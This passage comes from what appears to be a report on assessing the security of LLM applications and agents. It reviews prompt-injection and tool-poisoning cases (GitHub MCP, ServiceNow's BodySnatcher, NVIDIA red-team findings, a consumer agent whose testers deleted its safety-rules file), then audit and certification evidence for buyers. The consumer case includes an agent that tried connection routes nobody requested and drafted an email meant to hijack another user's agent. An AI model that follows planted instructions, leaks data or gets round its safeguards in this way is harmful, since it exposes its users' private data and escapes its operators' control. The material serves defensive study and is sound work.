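Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack path through GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent read and change code repositories. The source is an issue (a bug report or request), which anyone can post on a public repository. When the repository's owner asks an agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads one planted by an attacker and follows its instructions. It opens the owner's private repositories and copies what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. The pull request is the sink because anyone can read it.

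The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, whose training did not stop the attack. The agent could also access the private repositories, although the owner had asked only about the public one. The host application, Claude Desktop, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which would have interrupted the attack if the user had read the requests carefully. Invariant Labs argue that many users choose "always allow" instead, but they give no figure, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion.

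Invariant Labs stress that the server's code had no bug, so a scanner looking for faults in that code would have found nothing. Path analysis suits this case much better because the server's tools together make up the lethal trifecta. Invariant Labs report finding the path with their own toxic-flow analyser. The claim is easy to believe despite their commercial interest, because a person could find the same path by hand from a list of the tools.

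A model-only test could have shown that a planted issue would steer Claude, but not how much the agent could access, which determined how much the attack could leak.

The demonstration used a test account as the victim, and neither Invariant Labs nor DevClass reports a real one. The pull request revealed the account owner's private projects, salary and plan to move abroad.

GitHub's repairs came in stages. GitHub (2025) announced the first in August, and GitHub (2025) announced the others in December:

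| Change | On by default | Effect on the demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|
| Block tool calls that would put a detected secret into a public repository | Yes, but most users can override a block | Stops passwords and keys, but not a salary |
| Remove hidden text from issues and pull requests | Yes | None if the instructions are in plain view |
| Lockdown mode, which hides public content from people who can't change the repository's code | No | Cuts the path at its source |
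| Let users enable individual tools | No | Cuts the path at its sink if the user leaves out tools that write |

GitHub presents the choice of tools mainly as a way to shorten the model's input, but it is also a security control against this attack path. Both changes that block the path are optional. Lockdown mode also hides honest bug reports written by outsiders, which is why DevClass called an earlier proposal for such a filter crude.

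Lockdown mode later turned out to have an ordinary software fault. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could check one user's permissions with another user's credentials, then treat an outsider's text as trusted and pass it to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* traces the fault to code that kept using the first user's credentials for every later user, and lists version 1.1.2 as the fix. Tests of lockdown mode with a single account would not have found the fault.

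### BodySnatcher and the missing identity check

Companies use ServiceNow's platform to automate IT support and other internal work. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a flaw in the platform and named it BodySnatcher. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* describes the flaw, which became public in January 2026.

The vulnerability came from an interface that passes messages from outside chat programs, such as Slack, to ServiceNow's chatbot. A program connecting to it had to present a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The interface then identified the user by email address alone, without a password or second factor. Anyone who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could send requests as that administrator.

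Costello also found that an internal workflow would pass such requests to any active AI agent that the impersonated user had permission to run. One sample agent that came with the product could create records in any table. In his demonstration, the agent created a new account, which was the sink, and gave it administrator rights. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in.

The agent received what looked like an administrator's request and carried it out. The attack needed no planted text or jailbreak, so better training against prompt injection would not have helped. As in path C, the code accepted a claimed identity without checking it, but the agent made this flaw much more serious. Without the agent, an attacker could have done little more than message support staff in someone else's name, and the replies would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control.

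ServiceNow's own analysts could have found both faults by reading the configuration. A customer would have had more trouble, because nobody can tell from one installation that all the others use the same secret, and because ServiceNow hides part of the workflow's code. A test of the model alone would have missed the flaw.

TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported no known exploitation at the time of disclosure, and CISA's assessment in GCVE (2026) lists none either. AppOmni, which sells security for platforms like this one, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. ServiceNow says only that an attacker could impersonate a user and do whatever that user is allowed to do, a description TechInformed calls more conservative. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent when the impersonated user is an administrator.

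ServiceNow repaired its hosted installations within a week of the report and later removed the sample agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and GitHub took more than six months to offer lockdown mode. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but one would expect ServiceNow's repair to be faster, since adding an identity check is routine.

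### Four failures that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most were connected to a chat service. When the team exploited an agent, it typically found the same four failures.

The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network, so a colleague could use those credentials through the agent or even extract them.

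The team considers code execution the most damaging risk. Many agents have a tool that runs any command, so an attacker who influences the model's output can run commands too. Removing the tool may not be enough, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later executes. Developers sometimes use a second model to block dangerous commands, but that model tends to approve routine work such as installing a package or running tests, either of which can execute an attacker's code.

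Many agents also had no limits on outgoing connections, which let the testers connect directly to the machine an agent ran on. Where limits existed, the testers had to do everything through the agent, and their attacks became slower and less reliable.

Finally, agents could read passwords and access keys stored as plain text in files, command histories and environment variables. Limits on outgoing connections did not fully protect these secrets, because the testers could gradually persuade an agent to reveal them in the chat, which is itself a sink when the attacker is also the user.

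The support assistant has no command tool, but it shares two of these weaknesses. To address them, NVIDIA recommends much the same limits on destinations and permissions that cut paths A and C.

The four failures come from agents that the team had exploited, so they don't show how common each failure is among agents in general. NVIDIA also has a product to promote, since it makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends.

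### A consumer agent taken over through its own chat window

In July 2026, Mondaq published a testing team's account of assessing a consumer assistant. The team used only the chat window that every customer has. The agent would run commands in its cloud container, an isolated environment, and the team asked it to open a connection to the outside. When one route failed, the agent tried several others without being told to. The testers gained full control of the container.

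The agent's safety rules were in an ordinary text file that its own account could edit, so the testers deleted them. They also collected internal credentials, access tokens and private keys. Code execution, outgoing connections and exposed secrets are also three of the four failures that NVIDIA's team found. Finding them in two different products makes it more likely that these weaknesses are common, although both teams were looking for them.

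Some products deliberately give each user a place to run code, so control of the container is not necessarily a breach. The keys are more worrying if they give access to anything outside the container. The team also describes turning the agent into a tool for attacking other customers, but the evidence for this is weaker. The agent wrote a plan for breaking further into surrounding systems, which the testers did not carry out, and an email designed to hijack another user's agent, which they call a proof of concept.

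The account doesn't name the product, so outsiders can't check the findings or learn whether the developer has fixed them. The team wrote it for prospective clients, which gave them a reason to choose a dramatic case.

### Seven MCP clients compared

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven widely used applications that connect models to MCP servers. They set up a malicious server for tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in tool descriptions. This attack works only if the user has connected the attacker's server, whereas the attackers in the EchoLeak and GitHub cases needed only to send an email or post an issue.

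The instructions tried to make each client read private files, record the user's activity, show a deceptive link or download and run a script. "Unsafe" means that the attack succeeded undetected, and "partial" means that it ran with warnings or limitations:

| Client | Private files | Activity log | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
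| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor clearly did worst, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. Huang and colleagues name Cline as one of the two most secure clients, yet it ran the remote script, arguably the most harmful of the four attacks. They add that it did so when "explicitly instructed". If the user gave that instruction, the test shows a missing safeguard more than an attack by the server, much like the Aider case.

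The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the clients from those of their models. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline used it alongside another model. Gemini CLI ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow on an older Claude model and Cursor on its default selection. Huang and colleagues attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusal, so a client could become less safe when its user switches models. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because the team judged that a terminal can't display such links, so this result doesn't show how they would handle other attacks.

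The paper doesn't state how many times the team ran each attack, and a single run can easily give the wrong result when a model refuses only some of the time. The tests date from November 2025, so a company choosing a client now would need to repeat them on the current version. Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially. This finding about design may hold for longer than the individual test results.

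### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) describes a review of 100 agents, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which scored each agent on its exposure to attack, the damage it could do and its defences. The article says only 11% "survive a single hostile document", but that figure is the share of agents that combined high exposure with strong defences. An agent with little exposure would fall outside that group even if no document could hijack it. The article describes no attacks run on the agents, so nobody should quote the figure as a test result unless AIRQ's own method supports it.

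Disclosed cases can't supply the missing rate either. Suppose researchers examine 50 assistants, break five and publish only those five. Readers never learn about the other 45. Researchers also tend to choose famous products, and companies that sell security tools reported all three disclosed cases. Some flaws may never become public, because a supplier can fix a hosted service without any action by customers. Microsoft said in its advisory that it published EchoLeak's CVE entry only for transparency.

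Counts from penetration testers and bug-bounty operators need the same care. Their clients chose to pay for testing, so they may be more careful than average or may already suspect a problem. The share of findings rated critical depends on who scores them, as EchoLeak's two scores show, and the share fixed depends on how long the tester waited before counting.

The cases are much more useful as a source of tests. A benchmark designer probably wouldn't think of an allowed Teams address that fetches pages from other sites, or a secret that every customer shares. The shop's testers can check whether the chat window loads images through an address that fetches other sites. They can also ask the assistant's supplier whether each shop has its own secret, and log in as two customers in turn to see whether the second gets the first one's permissions.

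## What buyers are shown and what it proves

If the shop buys its support assistant from a supplier, it may never see the code or run an attack. It has to judge the assistant from documents, most of which cover the supplier's general security. Few would show whether a stranger could use a ticket to make the assistant email out a customer's records.

| Document | Who examines what | Period | Attacks run? | What the buyer can usually read |
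|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The supplier describes its own controls | The day of the answers | No | The answers |
| Penetration-test summary | A testing firm attacks an agreed part of the system | Days or weeks | Yes | A summary, seldom the full report |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor examines the supplier's security controls | Six to twelve months | Not by the auditor | The report, under a confidentiality agreement |
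| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body examines how the supplier manages AI | Three years, with annual checks | No | The certificate |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC tests an agent and an auditor examines the evidence | Twelve months, with tests at least every three | Yes | The certificate, and the reports if the supplier shares them |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The supplier describes its own AI controls | The day of the answers | No | An entry in a public registry |
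| STAR for AI, Level 2 | An outside assessor examines AI controls | Depends on the audit it extends | Mainly a review of documents and safeguards | An entry in a public registry |

### Documents about the supplier

A questionnaire costs little, but nobody outside the supplier has to check the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, has a standard one for AI services, which suppliers complete for Level 1 of the scheme described in its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The questions follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, whose June 2026 version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

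A supplier's honest answer can still mislead a buyer. If they ask whether the supplier restricts what its agent's tools can do, the supplier might say yes because refunds have a limit, even though the email tool accepts any address.

Suppliers can also have software grade their answers, and those that pass get a "Valid-AI-ted" badge on their registry entry. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* describes how this worked for the Alliance's older cloud questionnaire. Suppliers received their detailed scores privately, and members could resubmit as often as they liked, while non-members could do so up to ten times. If the same rules apply to the AI questionnaire, a buyer who sees the badge doesn't know which answers scored badly or how many tries the supplier needed. The software also grades only what the supplier wrote, so it can't check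 whether the email tool behaves as described.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor checks the supplier's security controls. A Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period of six to twelve months, according to Fini, a software vendor. The auditor might confirm, for example, that the supplier closed the accounts of employees who left and reviewed code before releasing it. This is useful to know about a company that holds customer records. But SOC 2 doesn't cover the risks specific to agents, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so path A could stay open even if every control in the report worked throughout the period.

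An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the supplier's management system for AI, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for handling risk. It lasts three years. The annual checks take two to five days or more and consist of reading documents and meeting the people responsible, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. This gives a buyer more reason to trust the certifier but doesn't extend what the certificate covers. A well-managed supplier could find path A, decide to accept the risk, record that decision properly and still be certified.

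Level 2 of STAR for AI extends an audit under another framework to cover the AI Controls Matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI FAQ* (2025) lists the frameworks it builds on as ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. Under the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors should check that safeguards are in place and, where relevant, review existing SOC 2 or ISO 42001 reports. Three assessments of a supplier may therefore rely on some of the same evidence, and the buyer should ask what new evidence each assessor collected.

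### Documents based on attacks

A penetration-test summary comes closer to what the shop needs because somebody attacked a running system. The supplier usually hires the testing firm, agrees the scope with it and gives buyers a letter of a few pages. The letter might report two serious findings, both fixed. An ordinary web test could well include path C, since testers routinely log in with two accounts and try to read one account's data from the other. Path A would probably go untested unless someone planted a ticket and waited for the search to return it. The shop can find out whether the test covered path A by asking if the ticket form and the email tool were both in scope.

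AIUC-1 deals with agents specifically. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six domains, including security, reliability and privacy. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor:

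1. The company chooses which agents to certify, and AIUC's team looks for gaps in its policies and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the company close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with tests for prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Most companies finish in about four to eight weeks. The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. Sensiba is another auditing firm, with provisional accreditation. The certificate lasts 12 months but lapses unless the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the certified vendor Fin.

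These tests, unlike any of the documents about the supplier, cover the kinds of failure behind paths A and B. But the shop can't tell from the certificate alone whether anyone tried a planted ticket. The supplier also receives the audit report and the test results, and the shop should ask for both. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to get the results of the latest quarterly test. He also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* supports this warning, since it lists controls to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse.

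AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, discusses a case much like path B, in which an agent attempts a refund that nobody authorised. AIUC would want to see the settings that limit the agent's tools, the limits on the number or value of transactions, and records of tool calls. An assessor would also try unauthorised actions. Human approval of refunds is a supplementary control that a company may select, so the shop can't assume from a certificate that a person approves them.

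### The dispute over AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The critic Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser, who reports the argument, compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers were the companies they rated. The criticism is about incentives, and Zeltser gives no example of AIUC passing an agent that should have failed.

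AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when a certified agent caused a loss. That is a fair point, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself and which losses its policies cover. If the support assistant leaked account records, some of the harm would fall on customers who have no policy and might never make a claim.

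Schellman says its findings are objective because it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. BSI, the British standards body, describes its role as auditing operational controls. But according to Sigman, AIUC helps repair the agent and then tests it, so an independent auditor may be examining the results of an adversarial test that was not independent.

The supplier also decides what to certify. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, so a supplier could put forward a version of the assistant without the email tool. A supplier has good reason to want some say in the scope, since it knows its system best. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, takes this view of assessments of their models, saying that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to give a useful result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues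 (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object that developers can then influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want research into other ways of paying for audits. Two of the paper's many contributors work at AIUC.

The shop is too small a customer to change who pays. It can still ask the supplier to have path A tested and name the source, the sink and the event that counts as success, and it would learn something even if the supplier declined.

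### Grading an auditor's independence

Under professional codes, an auditor is either independent or not, based on money and relationships. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes three scores, each from 0 to 3, with the lowest as the overall grade.

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence |
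|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier reviews itself | Same model, prompts, guardrails and tools | The agent itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same company | A different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | The provider or operator, who keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the supplier pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody unnoticed, once the record has been signed and witnessed |
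| 3 | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared learned component, or ordinary code makes the check | Nobody unnoticed, and protected hardware also guards against invented records |

The middle score is the unusual one. If the tester's model comes from the same family as the assistant's, both may miss the same attack, and adding more testers of that kind doesn't help much. When the misses of $n$ testers have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the group is worth only

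$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent testers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine LLM judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes. That implies a $\rho$ of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three. The experiment concerned judges of text, so the figure may not hold for security tests.

An auditor who doesn't learn which model the supplier uses can score at most 1 for technology. Ordinary logs score 1 for evidence. Many tests that a supplier pays an outside firm to run would therefore get an overall grade of 1, even if there were nothing wrong with the firm itself. The main evidence from the test of path A is stronger than ordinary logs because it is an email in the testers' own mailbox, which the supplier can't edit.

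The paper also estimates what different audits would catch, using values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured. In this estimate, an internal team whose second agent comes from the same model family would catch 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and report 60% of those, or 5.9% of the missed faults. This figure applies only to faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. A buyer should not use any of these figures as a detection rate.

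The estimates also give reason to doubt that the lowest score should be used as the grade. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records gets a grade of 1 but catches 51.6% of faults in the worst case, while an audit that scores 2 on all three scales gets a grade of 2 but catches 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that the single grade hides such differences and require auditors to publish all three scores, which buyers should ask for.

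Well-protected records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe 74 web addresses where a checking tool stopped reading at exactly its size limit. Even if signed and witnessed, those records would have covered only the first part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask that each record come with a statement of whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. A signed log of every email the assistant sent would be good evidence about path A's email route, but it would not show whether data left through a link.

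### An evidence record for path A

AIUC recommends that an assurance record identify the configuration, the dates and scope of testing, open findings, the person accountable and the changes that call for a new assessment. The supplier could do this for path A on a single page. All the details here are invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A ticket from the public form cannot make the assistant email account records to any address except the logged-in customer's registered one |
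| Version | Release 4.2, with the model version, system prompt and search settings attached; full copy of the ticket store from 1 September 2026 |
| Permissions | Search all tickets and articles, read account records, send email, pay refunds up to £100 |
| Attacker | An outsider who can submit tickets and knows about the email rule, but can't read the system prompt |
| Testers | An outside firm that the supplier chose and paid; the models it used to write attacks are listed |
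| Method | Tickets planted through the form, with a new session for each attempt; success means a marked record arrives in the testers' mailbox |
| First result | 11 successes in 200 sessions: one ticket tried 100 times, and ten others tried ten times each |
| Repair | The email code now rejects every address except the registered one |
| Retest | No successes in the same 200 sessions or in 300 attempts by an adaptive attacker; the model still requested a forbidden email in 12 of the 200; the email code refused all 40 forbidden requests sent to it directly |
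| Ordinary tasks | 93 of 100 completed before the repair, 91 after |
| Remaining risk | Path B is open up to the refund limit; the testers did not try path C, or links and images in the chat window |
| Validity ends if | The supplier changes the email code, adds another way to send data out, or changes how customers update their address |
| Accountable | The supplier's head of product security |

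The claim is deliberately narrow. It mentions the logged-in customer's address because, if path C is open, the assistant could still email one customer's record to another. The claim depends mostly on the check in the email code, since 500 failed attempts alone would not rule out a low success rate. Replacing the model would therefore make the session counts out of date but would not undo the repair.

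By contrast, if a supplier said only that the assistant "passed red teaming", the shop couldn't tell which version the testers attacked, whether the email tool was switched on, or what would have counted as failing. A supplier could have said the same about the filter in the earlier repeat test because it blocked the original ticket, even though new tickets got past it.

The shop can also act on the record. Seeing that path B is open, it could lower the refund limit before it signs, which it would have no reason to do if it were told only "passed red teaming."

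AIUC recommends supporting such a record with logs of inputs, tool calls, permissions and results over the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### How much the supplier should disclose

Suppliers have good reason to withhold some of this, because the text of a successful ticket or a public notice that path B is open would help an attacker. Buyers have equally good reason to be suspicious, since a supplier that edits its own summary can leave out the worst result.

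Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors see confidential material, if necessary on the company's premises and under a strict agreement, and publish their conclusions. Outsiders would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. AIUC similarly suggests tailoring the detail to the reader but drawing every version from the same evidence.

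This works for the record of path A, which contains no attack text. The supplier could publish the claim, the method and the retest, and show the remaining risks to buyers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The testing firm should write or at least approve the public version. Keeping the defence itself secret is less important, because the testers already assumed in the retest that the attacker knew the email rule, and a check that works only while it is secret is weak.

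Every version, however short, should state the system tested, the number of attempts, the date and who chose the testers, even though none of these facts would help anyone write a ticket.

### The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
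|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the system's internals, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
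| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered the upper two levels not yet feasible.

A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the safeguards are very poor. This distinction is worth keeping for ordinary LLM applications because buyers often read a certificate's level as a security score. Each level also usefully comes with a list of what the audit could not detect, which few penetration-test summaries include.

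The difference between the first two levels also applies to the shop. At the first level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, while at the second they repeat some of its tests and check that the system they examined is the one in use. The support assistant's testers could confirm that the supplier has installed release 4.2 for this shop and that the email rule is switched on there. That would take hours and need no access to the model's internals.

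Much of the rest does not apply to the shop. It has no use for a search for secret training runs, and the cheapest audit would probably cost more than the assistant. But the shop can easily heed the paper's warning about "abstraction errors", which auditors make when they examine a single component and draw a conclusion about the whole. The shop would make this error if it accepted the model developer's safety tests as evidence about its own email tool. AIUC similarly says that an assessment of the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment has adequate controls.

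### When an agent runs the penetration test

A supplier may have its assistant tested by an autonomous program, as in the Dreadnode study. The buyer then has to trust two AI systems. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes five properties for the software that surrounds the testing model and controls what it can do:

| Property | Requirement | How to test it |
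|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Every finding needs a record, such as a server's response, that a check outside the model accepts | Supply a fabricated record; the program must not report the finding as fact |
| Non-destructive claim reduction | The program cuts an exaggerated finding down to what the evidence supports | Supply a proven fault with unproven harm; the finding must stay, with a lower rating |
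| Computed severity | The program calculates severity from demonstrated harm and records potential harm separately | Supply two faults of one type with different demonstrated harm; the scores must differ |
| Enforced authorisation | The program refuses targets outside a signed permission | Try redirects, disguised addresses and expired permissions |
| Tamper-evident accountability | The program keeps a log in which later changes show | Remove, alter and reorder entries |

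The third property would affect how a tester reports path A. The demonstrated severity could not exceed 6.9 out of 10 if the assistant reached the email tool but no data came out, but could reach 8.9 if a record arrived. The report would also give the potential severity in both cases, so a careful tester who stopped before taking real data would not make the fault look harmless.

dos Santos tried the last two properties on NeuroSploit, an open-source testing program that he develops himself. It correctly rejected forged permissions and flagged an expired one. It also removed a forbidden machine from the list of targets its agents could attack. But when he made the main target of the whole run a machine outside the permission, NeuroSploit scanned it anyway and logged the start of the run as allowed. He reports this as a gap between his specification and his software, and scores the property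 as only partly met. For a hosted assistant, the same fault could send a test into another shop's data.

The log reveals isolated changes, but someone with full access could rebuild the whole chain of entries undetected unless an outside party holds a copy of its fingerprint. NeuroSploit does not yet have this safeguard.

Strict evidence rules can also hide real faults. On a practice website known to contain a database flaw, NeuroSploit scheduled 245 agents but confirmed nothing, because none produced the required proof before the run ended. A buyer who reads "no confirmed findings" should ask whether the same program found known faults elsewhere. In an earlier run on a similar site, NeuroSploit reported 27 findings, but the files omit the model version and the severity calculations. Dos Santos claims only that one program can combine the five properties, and he has not compared its performance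 with other programs.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*. Synack, which sells adversarial testing, argues that suppliers need it to show that their systems meet these standards. The high-risk rules cover uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I. After this year's amendments, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, as Ghanem and Al-Bander report.

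An assistant that answers questions about parcels and refunds would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop should not expect Article 15 to produce evidence about path A. If a company bought an agent to screen job applicants, the supplier would have to meet Article 15, and the company would have to monitor the system as its user. Even so, the Act lets some suppliers assess their own conformity, while others need an outside body. It also requires automatic logs but does not require that they be protected against tampering.

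A narrower law in New York City, Local Law 144, has required independent bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions since 2023. It defines independence by who the auditor is and who controls them, and a bias audit would not test for prompt injection. A UK government toolkit from September 2026 has public-sector teams consider testing by people outside the project, but the teams assess themselves.

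For most buyers of ordinary LLM applications, the contract will matter more than any of these laws. AIUC's list of useful evidence includes audit rights and a requirement that the supplier announce changes. The shop could write both into its contract, along with a right to an updated record for path A whenever the supplier changes the email code.

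## Where combined programmes fall short

In a combined programme, the path analyst, penetration tester and red team work from each other's results instead of reporting separately. Sharing results should help, but it takes time that the groups could spend on their own work, and it lets one group's mistakes spread to the others.

### The claim for one programme

Snyk's *Why Your AI Application Is Exposed* (2026) describes an imaginary company assistant with three reassuring security reports. The web scanner finds nothing open, the model passes its jailbreak tests, and the code scanner gives a command-running function a low rating because no web address leads straight to it. The reports are accurate, but none covers the route through the model, which an attacker then uses to call that function.

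Snyk responds by combining three kinds of testing. An automated scanner maps the running application and passes its findings to penetration testers, who attack individual components many times and turn each successful attack into an automatic check for later versions. Red teamers look for longer chains of steps and add any new technique to the same set of checks. Snyk claims that each assessment makes the next one faster, cheaper and more accurate.

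The example is a good argument for following a path from end to end, but a weaker one for a single programme, because a competent red team hired separately could have found the same route. Snyk, which sells security testing, cites no trial but claims that sharing architecture diagrams and prompt formats cuts model calls per assessment from 15,500 to about 2,000. That would be a large saving, but it doesn't show how many flaws the testers find. A company could also give the same diagrams to three separate firms instead of running a single programme.

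AgentLens and ChainFuzzer provide better evidence for sharing results, because both found fewer vulnerabilities when their developers removed the step that finds attack paths. These experiments changed one part of each tool and did not compare a whole programme, including its repairs and reports, with separate engagements at the same cost.

### A trial at equal cost

A fair trial of combined programmes could have two teams assess each of 20 LLM applications on the same budget, which would have to include the hours spent on meetings and handovers. In one team, analysts, testers and developers would share results as they worked. In the other, each group would start from the same system description and see no other group's findings until the end. The teams should swap arrangements between applications so that a difference in skill doesn't decide the outcome.

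Developers would then repair two copies of each application, using one team's findings for each copy. A third group would attack both copies with a fixed number of attempts, without knowing which copy was which. The main results would be how many harmful paths were still open and how many ordinary tasks each copy could complete. This is a better measure than counting the flaws each team reported, because a team can report many flaws with the same cause, or find a flaw that the developers then fail to fix.

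The effort such a trial takes may explain why vendors argue from examples. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared four techniques on a single conventional application. Between them, the project's four graduate students put in eleven months full time and another twenty part time. They also had help from an undergraduate and used coursework from a large security class. The researchers estimated that firm statistical conclusions about which technique finds the most vulnerabilities would require at least 10 to 20 more applications, which they called impractical.

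### An older comparison on conventional software

Elder and colleagues tested OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code, using four techniques. In the planned manual tests, people followed written test cases based on an OWASP standard. In the exploratory tests, they looked for flaws using their own knowledge and what they had just learned. The other two techniques used automated tools, one to attack the running system and the other to scan its code.

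| Technique | Distinct flaws | More severe flaws | Flaws no other technique found | Flaws per hour, student teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual tests | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual tests | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated dynamic tests | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Only about 30 of the 1,033 flaws were found by more than one technique. Static analysis found by far the most flaws, but exploratory testing found more of the severe ones.

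Because 62 students contributed to the exploratory tests, the totals do not compare the methods at equal effort. The hourly rates come closer to doing so, but they rely on the students' own records of their time. Skill also made a large difference. The researchers found an estimated 18 to 32 flaws per hour with static analysis, many times the students' rate.

The low overlap probably carries over to LLM applications, where reading the code and running attacks also provide different information. The problem of counting alerts instead of flaws carries over too. The dynamic tools raised 787 correct alerts for just 23 flaws, so a trial that counted alerts would have greatly overstated their productivity.

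The figures don't carry over to LLM applications, because OpenMRS was a conventional application and the tests did not involve planted instructions. The study also doesn't support combining the techniques, because Elder and colleagues ran them separately. Their results are a reason to use several techniques, whether or not the people using them talk to one another. If anything, the success of the exploratory testers is a reason to let some testers work without the analysts' list of paths.

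### When one omission reaches every document

Suppose the shop lets people add a message to a gift and stores the message in the recipient's account record. The analyst lists the ticket form and the chat window as sources but forgets the gift message, so the testers only plant tickets and type into the chat. The developers limit the search to each customer's own tickets and staff articles, which cuts paths A and B as drawn. The supplier then tells buyers that outsiders can no longer trigger a refund.

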